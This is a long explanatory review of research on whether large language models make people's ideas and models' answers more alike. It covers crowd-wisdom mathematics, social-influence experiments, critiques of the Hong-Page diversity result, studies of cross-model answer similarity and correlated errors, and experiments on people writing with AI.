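# Do large language models homogenize ideas and weaken collective intelligence?

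## The concern, and why groups depend on diversity

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to judge, decide or solve problems better than its members do alone. Juries, prediction markets and Wikipedia rely on it. Its simplest form is an average of individual answers. In 1944 the researcher Klugman asked soldiers when the Second World War would reach an armistice, and their mean answer was more accurate than 85% of the individual answers, according to *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018). Averages like this do well when people err in different directions, because their errors partly cancel.

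Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in response to requests. Many people now consult the same few models before they write, judge or decide. If the models' answers influence everyone in the same way, people may start making the same mistakes rather than different ones. The concern is usually called homogenization, meaning a fall in the variety of what different people, or different models, produce.

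In a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jason Burton of Copenhagen Business School and 27 co-authors considered whether large language models homogenize knowledge. *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, the Max Planck Society's press release on the article, lists this among the open research questions. The team was more definite about false consensus. Because models learn from what is online, their answers may leave out minority viewpoints, and readers may then believe in an agreement that does not exist. The researchers also feared that people who get their answers from a model will lose the motivation to contribute to Wikipedia or to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

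They also expected benefits. Translation and writing help can bring people into a discussion who would otherwise stay out, and a model can speed up the search for ideas, supply facts, summarize opinions and help find common ground. Some of this should raise diversity. A group becomes more varied when it gains members who previously could not follow its language, even if each of them then writes a little more like the rest. So evidence that people's ideas have converged does not by itself show that their groups do worse.

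### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose a town asks its residents to write in with ideas for cutting traffic. They may use the same stock phrases but propose quite different schemes. They may share an idea, such as a congestion charge, but describe it in different styles. They may share an opinion, such as that pedestrians matter more than drivers. Or they may share an error, such as assuming that a congestion charge would halve traffic when it would cut it by a tenth.

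Only shared errors directly affect whether a group gets a factual question right. Error correlation is the degree to which judges are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Shared ideas matter when a group has to search for a solution, because it can't choose one nobody has thought of. With shared opinions, there is often no right answer, and the harm is that some views go unrepresented. Shared wording may not harm a group. Much of the evidence about AI concerns wording and ideas. For example, different models often give similar answers to open questions, and stories that people write with AI help are more alike than stories they write without it.

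Studies of homogenization often measure how alike texts are by embedding similarity. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts close in meaning get similar lists. The score measures how similar two lists are. Topic, style and content all affect the score, so a rise does not by itself show which of them has become more alike. Even sentences with opposite meanings, such as "The bridge will hold" and "The bridge will not hold", can score as similar.

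### What lost variety costs a crowd

For numerical estimates there is an exact account of what variety is worth. Scott Page, an economist, named it the diversity prediction theorem. Write θ for the truth, xᵢ for each person's estimate and x̄ for the average of the n estimates. Then

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the crowd's average estimate equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. This follows because each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the crowd's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged across people, the cross term vanishes because differences from an average sum to zero. The result holds for any list of numbers, so people don't need to be independent, unbiased or well informed.

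Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 80, 90, 110 and 140. Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25, while the average individual squared error is 550. The difference, 525, is the variance of their estimates. Now suppose all four consult an AI and move halfway to its answer.

| What the four people do | Their estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
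|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80, 90, 110, 140 | 550 | 525 | 25 |
| Move halfway to an AI answer of 120 | 100, 105, 115, 130 | 287.5 | 131.25 | 156.25 |
| Move halfway to an AI answer of 100 | 90, 95, 105, 120 | 137.5 | 131.25 | 6.25 |

The variance falls by the same amount in both AI cases, but the crowd's error grows sixfold when the AI's answer is 120 and falls to a quarter when it is 100. Lost diversity therefore harms a crowd only when individual accuracy does not improve enough to make up for it.

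In the same example, any AI answer between about 54 and 136 lowers the average individual error of the four people, but only an answer between 85 and 105 lowers the error of the crowd. Across the rest of the wider range, the typical user is better off for having asked, and would be right to say so, while the group as a whole gets worse. An experiment that scores people one at a time cannot detect the group's loss of accuracy.

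More variance does not always make a crowd more accurate. If a fifth person guesses 300, the variance rises about twelvefold, to 6,504. The crowd's squared error also rises, from 25 to 1,936, because the new guess adds more to the average individual error than to the variance.

Correlation gives another way to count the cost. Imagine n judges whose errors all have the same variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between every pair. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m fully independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

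m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to about ten independent ones. A million judges are also equivalent to about ten, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula covers only the scatter of errors around any bias the judges share, and averaging does not reduce that bias.

The effect of AI depends on how correlated people's errors already are. If their errors were wholly independent, a model that introduced a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the thousand judges to the equivalent of about ten independent ones. If the correlation is already 0.1 and the model raises it to 0.2, the effective number falls from ten to five. This loss is much smaller, and real groups are surely closer to this case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that even people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information and process it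 in similar ways. It also cites evidence that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with a machine's. An AI can therefore add variety to a panel by casting one separate vote, but it can reduce variety if every member consults it before voting.

A similar logic applies to yes-or-no questions. If judges are independent and each is right more than half the time, their majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Shared causes of error can keep the vote's failure rate from falling to zero, and Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that this happens exactly when those causes can push the judges' accuracy below chance. If some questions mislead most people in the same way, adding voters will not correct the vote on those questions.

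### When people see one another's answers

Long before chatbots, psychologists and network scientists studied a related problem by testing what happens to a crowd when its members learn what others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. The experimenters paid only for accuracy, so students had no financial reason to conform for its own sake.

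Estimates converged whenever students saw one another's answers, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Starting from the middle estimates, an observer had to include roughly one more person on each side to bracket the true value than in groups that saw no answers. The students also grew more confident. Lorenz and his co-authors concluded that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

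Becker uses the theorem to object that if variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen too. Farrell's later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that it had. Becker's simulations also suggest that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the crowd's error. The objection seems right about the crowd's average, but it doesn't affect the other two results, which are the ones closest to false consensus. When people's answers cluster and they become more confident in them, those answers look like stronger evidence than they are.

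Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. Some people worked alone. The rest joined networks of 40, in which each person saw the average answer of their direct contacts and could revise twice. In the decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, diversity, measured by the spread of estimates, fell by 43%. Yet the average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their group averages did not improve.

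The likely explanation is that people with more accurate initial estimates revised them less, which gave them more weight in the final mean. People with larger initial errors made larger revisions, even after the researchers adjusted for how far each person had started from their contacts' average. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, however, Becker found that individuals improved but the group's mean did not measurably change.

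Centralized networks, in which one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else, showed no reliable gain. The group moved toward whatever that person happened to believe. When the central person's estimate pulled toward the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%; when it pulled away, the error rose by 19%. The central person did not need to be more accurate than the group to help it, only to err on the other side. (In the worked example, an AI answer of 88 is further from the truth than the crowd's 105, but it pulls the average to 96.5 and cuts the squared error by half.)

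A language model that everyone consults is in roughly the same position as that central person. The comparison is imperfect because Becker and his colleagues chose the central person at random, whereas people turn to a model expecting it to know more than they do, and often it does. A model also gives different answers to different users. Still, the experiment suggests that we should judge a widely used adviser by whether its errors run in the same direction as the crowd's, not only by how much it narrows opinion.

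Even the advantage of decentralized groups depends on the task. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), which Burton also co-authored, pools four experiments with 2,885 participants in total, including experiments by Lorenz's and Becker's teams. Decentralized influence led to lower error when first estimates were roughly normally distributed, but centralized influence did better when they had a long tail of very large guesses. For example, the Zurich students' first estimates of the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 averaged 838, although the true number was 198 and most students guessed too low. A few very large guesses dominate an average like that, and one influential person, even one chosen at random, usually pulls it back toward a reasonable value. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of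 Crowds* (2012), which fits a mathematical model to an earlier experiment, similarly concludes that whether influence helps or harms in general is an ill-defined question, because the answer depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd was to begin with.

### When the group has to find a solution

Averaging doesn't help a group solve problems such as designing an engine. The best-known argument for diversity on this kind of problem comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and simple agents that search the ring for high values. Each agent is an ordered list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to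 one. The agents take turns. When one gets stuck, the next starts from that point, and the group stops only at a point where every member is stuck.

Hong and Page ranked all the possible agents by their solo scores and compared the ten best with ten drawn at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The top agents had similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summarized the result as "diversity trumps ability." However, ability varied little among the agents. In one representative run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing agents at random lowered the group's average ability only slightly.

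Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result. They assumed that agents never make a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that at least one agent can improve on any solution short of the best, and that there is a single best agent. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of top performers from a large enough pool.

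The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both halves. The theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, and Thompson gives a counterexample with four points, two of them tied in value. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem but leaves it close to trivial. Suppose there are six distinct agents. A group of fifty drawn at random, with repeats, will almost surely contain all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will all be copies of the single best agent. By assumption, all six together always succeed and the best agent alone sometimes fails, so the mixed group wins. The theorem does not apply to a firm hiring from a pool of real applicants, because the pool does not contain thousands of copies of each person.

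Thompson argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness, a familiar idea in computer science, rather than the value of diversity. When Thompson reran it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, those groups did worse than the median random group. The measure is also odd, because it counts the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as entirely different even though they contain the same steps.

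Page replied to Thompson in 2015 and Kuehn in 2017. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) judge that the replies easily deal with the flaw in the theorem and that Thompson's other points do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. They also consider the point about randomness refuted, since some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Their own replication supports the simulation, with random groups of nine beating the best nine on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes.

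But Grim and his colleagues then raise a difficulty that seems more serious. On a ring of random values, an agent that does well on one problem is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so the "best" agents are merely lucky. When the researchers smoothed the landscape so that neighbouring points had related values, skill began to carry over between problems, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. Other changes to the model, such as a larger set of search methods, can reverse this result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that models of this type give no reliable evidence of when. *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) repeats Thompson's complaint that the theorem is trivial, and supports it by proving simple versions that don't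 involve probability.

"Diversity trumps ability," then, does not hold as a general law. It is still true that a relay stops only where all its members are stuck, and that a copy of an existing member adds nothing. Thompson thought this too obvious to deserve a theorem, and remarked that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten people probably would not. People who each bring the same model's first suggestion to a meeting are more like the ten algorithms than Thompson's ten people are, but they are not exact copies, because a model's answers vary between requests and people change what they are given.

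## Do different models give the same answers?

Residents who ask AI models how to cut the town's traffic could still bring different ideas to the meeting if they use different models. One might ask Anthropic's Claude, another Google's Gemini and a third DeepSeek, from China. Even if each model repeats itself, the three together could restore much of the lost variety, provided their answers differ from one another.

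### The "Artificial Hivemind" and a reanalysis

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Allen School, 2026). The team collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 of them. They sent each request 50 times to each of more than 70 models, using settings that let a model's answers vary between attempts. The paper covers 25 of the models in detail.

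The answers varied little. For 79% of requests, a model's 50 answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a description of some phone cases.

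In the paper's main example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and reported that the answers formed "just two primary clusters." The larger centred on "time is a river" and the smaller on "time is a weaver."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this experiment with 15 mostly newer models and disagreed with the original description. A language model read their 750 answers and recorded what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and many other comparisons were rarer still. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares total more than 100%.) In the answers that the original team shared from 43 of its models, the river appeared in 90.2%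 and weaving in 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues now write of "two visually prominent regions" in the map instead of two clusters.

In one respect the correction makes the sameness look worse, because one metaphor dominates rather than two. The long tail is also less useful than it sounds, because much of it comes from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. But time was a favourable topic for the original paper, since answers about it were among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

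Their second objection is to the baseline for the similarity scores. The original paper used answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score far higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

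Part of the original finding still holds. The original paper's same-request pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so a shared subject does not explain all the similarity. However, this figure comes from repeated answers by single models, which makes it weaker evidence about whether different models agree. To test that more directly, the researchers took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request and counted how many models had produced them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer.

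Neither team has reliable human answers to compare with the models'. Writers have likened time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Counting one-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree," asked for a single word, repeated each prompt eight times, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools, and rose 92% of the flowers. Replies varied much more in other categories. The most common virtue, honesty, made up only 23%, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When the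 prompt was to pick any word, 46% of replies were "serendipity."

The one-word limit does not seem to create this pattern. When Parikh removed it and counted the first definite answer in each reply, oak still accounted for 95%. Small or unusual models don't explain it either, since the major companies' models gave answers at least as uniform as those of the whole set.

Parikh's census can be compared with human answers because 20 of its categories match those in published psychological norms, which record the members of a category that people think of first. On average, the top answer in a category made up 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named oak first. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared in 3 of 828 model replies. Models' answers were clearly more varied than people's in one category, countries, because 66% of the people named their own,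 the United States.

The comparison is inexact because the people listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first item on each list, while the models gave only one word. The people were also US undergraduates around 2004, and a broader sample would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. But the 20 matching categories tend to have an obvious leading example, so the models' 69% is higher than it would be across the full census. Agreement on one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, does a group no harm, and it doesn't show whether models also agree in their arguments, plans or style.

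The census is more useful for estimating what a second opinion adds. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution." The three answers can still differ. If three randomly chosen models are each asked to name a tree, all three will say oak about 86% of the time. But in a category where the top answer has a 58% share, all three will give it only about a fifth of the time, so asking all three will usually produce an alternative. The alternatives are also fairly predictable. For example, mustard accounts for 91% of condiment answers other than ketchup.

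It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different providers. On a test asking for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers (one minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 hivemind requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. These distances are based on embeddings of whole responses, so some of the fall could come from models laying out lists in the same way. In the census, later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

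Models' factual claims may even be getting more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, split models' answers on 155 topics into separate claims and grouped the claims that implied one another. In three of four model families, newer versions made more varied claims than older ones. All 27 models still offered less variety than a basic web search, but giving a model retrieved documents to work from narrowed the gap.

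### Where the sameness arises

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of requests paired with suitable answers. In preference training, they adjust it toward answers that rank higher in comparisons. Some then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to math problems.

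Many researchers have attributed the sameness to the stages after pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examined four open models whose developers had released a copy from each of these stages. Answers to the 100 hivemind requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and the later stages made them only a little more similar.

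To test whether fine-tuning had created the similarity, the researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, themselves. They used about a thousand examples, 30 of which showed the model how to phrase a metaphor without mentioning any of the five test topics. For four of the five topics, the tuned model still used one metaphor clearly more often than any other, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common metaphor, that metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When the example compared the topic to a food, as in "Time is a sandwich," the model did not adopt the comparison, and it continued to describe time as a river. The model adopted an implausible metaphor about time only after the researchers included five to seven copies of it.

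Fortier and colleagues also got base models, which have no fine-tuning, to give these favourite answers. Given only a prompt to complete a metaphor about time, the models compared it to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help" before the prompt to imitate a chatbot, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

However, two other base models mostly gave "a thief" under the same prompt. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but the most common comparison for nostalgia was a time machine in one model, a blanket in another and a ghost in the third. A model can therefore often repeat the same answer while other models give different ones. The experiments cover only five metaphor topics and fine-tune one small model, and the researchers did not examine the pretraining text.

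The census supports the same conclusion with a different measure. Parikh compared successive versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, with the most common answers from the 105 models. The base version gave the common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase came from learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also checked the probabilities that base models assigned to about six leading answers in each category. Base models already favoured the common answer, ranking it first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning OLMo did not raise that share, but it did raise the common answer's portion of those answers' total probability from 44% to 58%.

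No one has yet explained why base models favour these particular answers. Word frequency alone does not explain it. "Potato" is more common in written English than "carrot," but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers.

Some favourite words, such as "serendipity", may instead enter during fine-tuning. The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word, while the fine-tuned version produced it 14% of the time. Parikh found that the fine-tuning data included an artificial random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, though this is only a correlation. The stage at which models lose variety can also depend on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of one model family and found that one lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning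 and the other in preference training.

### What prompting can change

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that only changes to training could fix the repetition, because a sampling method meant to increase variety had left most of it in place. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, and that this method had never been shown to increase variety. They reworded the request instead. One version asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés, and another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

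All five rewordings increased variety, as measured by embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

Parikh found a similar limit when asking 44 models for "an unusual fruit" in an earlier round of the census. The wording raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Asking for something unusual can help one person avoid apples, but a group whose members all do so will mostly get the same two fruits.

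Instructions that differ from person to person should vary a model's answers more than a standard request for originality. When Fortier and colleagues gave a base model nature-themed examples, its metaphors shifted toward mist, seeds and fog. Residents who describe their own streets and journeys to a model may similarly get different traffic schemes, although none of these experiments tests that.

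These results record a model's first answer to a short request with no context, so they don't show that models cannot produce new ideas. A model that answers "apple" can also produce "rambutan," and its first answer depends partly on its settings. Of 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, 22 gave less conventional answers without it. To find out whether a model can produce new ideas, researchers would have to give it a problem, let it search for solutions, and check whether any are both original and sound.

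### Shared mistakes

A group's accuracy depends more directly on whether models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

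Agreement between models can easily exceed what random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error, and such questions make up more of the remaining "errors" as models improve.

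Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. It is unclear how far this applies to the free-text answers that most people ask for.

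Correlated judgments can matter even when there is no known correct answer. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is harm, but applying to more firms helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had judged independently.

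In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors had a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and about 0.59 between answers from different models. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with using several copies of each one, though no mixture did better than the most accurate model in it. These were fairly small models, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

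## Experiments on people who write and think with AI

People who ask a model for ideas can reject them, change them or combine them with their own, so similar answers from models don't necessarily lead to similar work. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how good the work is and how similar the pieces are to one another.

### Better stories that are more alike

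In one of the first such experiments, 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults (Doshi and Hauser, 2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*). One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five.

Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI. Stories by writers offered one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) than stories by people working alone. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%.

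Less creative writers gained the most. Before the task, everyone took a short creativity test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%, which put their stories level with those of high scorers. High scorers' ratings barely changed.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the embedding similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. GPT-4 received the same request for every writer on a topic, which probably made its ideas more alike than they would be in ordinary use. But writers could not copy and paste the ideas, which probably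 limited the convergence.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer gets better ratings by using AI, but if everyone uses it, the stories become more alike. However, each evaluator read only six stories. Someone who had already read hundreds of AI-assisted stories might find the next one less novel, so each writer's benefit could shrink as more writers use AI, which would give them a reason to write something different.

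Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether rewarding originality makes writing with AI more varied. In one trial 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half had a chatbot they could use freely. Some could earn a bonus for being original compared with other participants, and others for technical quality. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied. The stories were also more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. People rewarded for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. Their writing was still less varied than that of people working alone, so competing to be original seems to reduce the loss of variety without eliminating it. People with more experience using AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar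 texts.

### How much variety is lost

Some brainstorming tasks show a far larger loss of diversity. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% of other participants' ideas, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle," the Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports. This was an extreme case, but ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of the researchers' 45 comparisons. The users often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, which may be part of the cause.

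The broadest estimate comes from de Rooij and Biskjaer's review *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), which pools 61 results from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334. This means the average similarity score was higher with AI than without it by about a third of a standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work will have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

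That is a small effect by the usual standards, and d does not measure how many distinct ideas a group loses. The same d could result from a slight shift in everyone's wording or from a minority submitting the same idea.

The effect was strongest in tasks that asked for solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the likely explanation that people lean more heavily on the model's predictable suggestions when a task demands a specific solution. But a very tight constraint also limits what people think of by themselves. Meincke and his colleagues suggest this is why one of their experiments showed no clear loss. The loss is probably greatest when people would have found many different solutions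 but a model favours a few. The town's request for ideas to cut traffic seems to be such a case.

Most of these experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with one in which nobody does. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the cases in between. They measure collective diversity, meaning how varied a pool of ideas from many people is, as the average difference between two works drawn at random. If a fraction x of people use AI, then

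D(x) = (1 − x)² D_H + x² D_A + 2x(1 − x) D_HA

D_H is the average difference between two unassisted works, D_A between two assisted works, and D_HA between one of each. The weights are the chances of drawing each kind of pair.

Suppose D_H is 0.6, D_A is 0.4 and D_HA is 0.6. Diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.4 if everyone uses AI, but only to 0.55 if half do, which is a quarter of the full loss. If AI-assisted works differ more from unassisted ones, so that D_HA is 0.65, diversity rises at first and stays above its original level until a third of people use AI, though it still falls to 0.4 if everyone does.

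Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people working with and without AI. Diversity generally fell as the share of AI users rose, and it fell most steeply when the researchers assumed that users copied the AI's answer.

### Who supplies the idea

The loss also depends on what people use AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compared AI ideation, where the AI supplies the idea, with AI refinement, where a person supplies the idea and the AI improves the wording. Their experiment included 644 people, about half of them non-native English speakers with 34 different first languages.

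Each person wrote four metaphors, on topics such as the most boring class they had ever taken, and explained why each fitted. Some worked alone. In the ideation group, GPT-4o first offered five metaphors with explanations. In the refinement group, people wrote their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so higher scores mean less variety.

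| How people worked | Similarity, native speakers | Similarity, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refinement | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideation made the metaphors more alike, while AI refinement left them about as varied as those of people working alone. The refinement result is unsurprising, because people wrote each metaphor before seeing any GPT-4o output for it. But when Dong and Yakura analysed each metaphor together with its explanation, the refinement group's texts were more alike than those of people working alone, and no more varied than the ideation group's.

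Dong and Yakura conclude that refinement preserves ideas but makes their expression more uniform. That may understate the loss, because GPT-4o suggested reasons as well as wording, and the reasons may have converged too. Nguyen and colleagues also compared whole texts, and found that they varied less than those of people working alone, even when people wrote the first draft and the AI only finalized it. Still, a group that mainly needs different starting ideas has good reason to collect them from its members before they consult a model.

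Non-native speakers working alone produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This advantage was still detectable when participants used AI for refinement, but not when they used it for ideation. However, a direct test found no statistically significant change in the gap under ideation, so the advantage may have only shrunk, or not changed at all. Non-native speakers in the AI groups could work with GPT-4o in their own language and have the result translated. The 37% who did so tended to produce the most varied metaphors, but they chose this option themselves, so working in their own language may not be the cause.

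A separate panel's ratings show why people might prefer ideation anyway. Ideation raised scores for aptness and explanation quality by three to four points out of 100 for both native and non-native speakers, and scores for novelty and surprise by nearly five points for native speakers. Refinement raised native speakers' scores by about three points on each measure but had no detectable benefit for non-native speakers. So native speakers who chose refinement could keep much of the gain in ratings while still contributing their own ideas, but non-native speakers would have to give up their gain.

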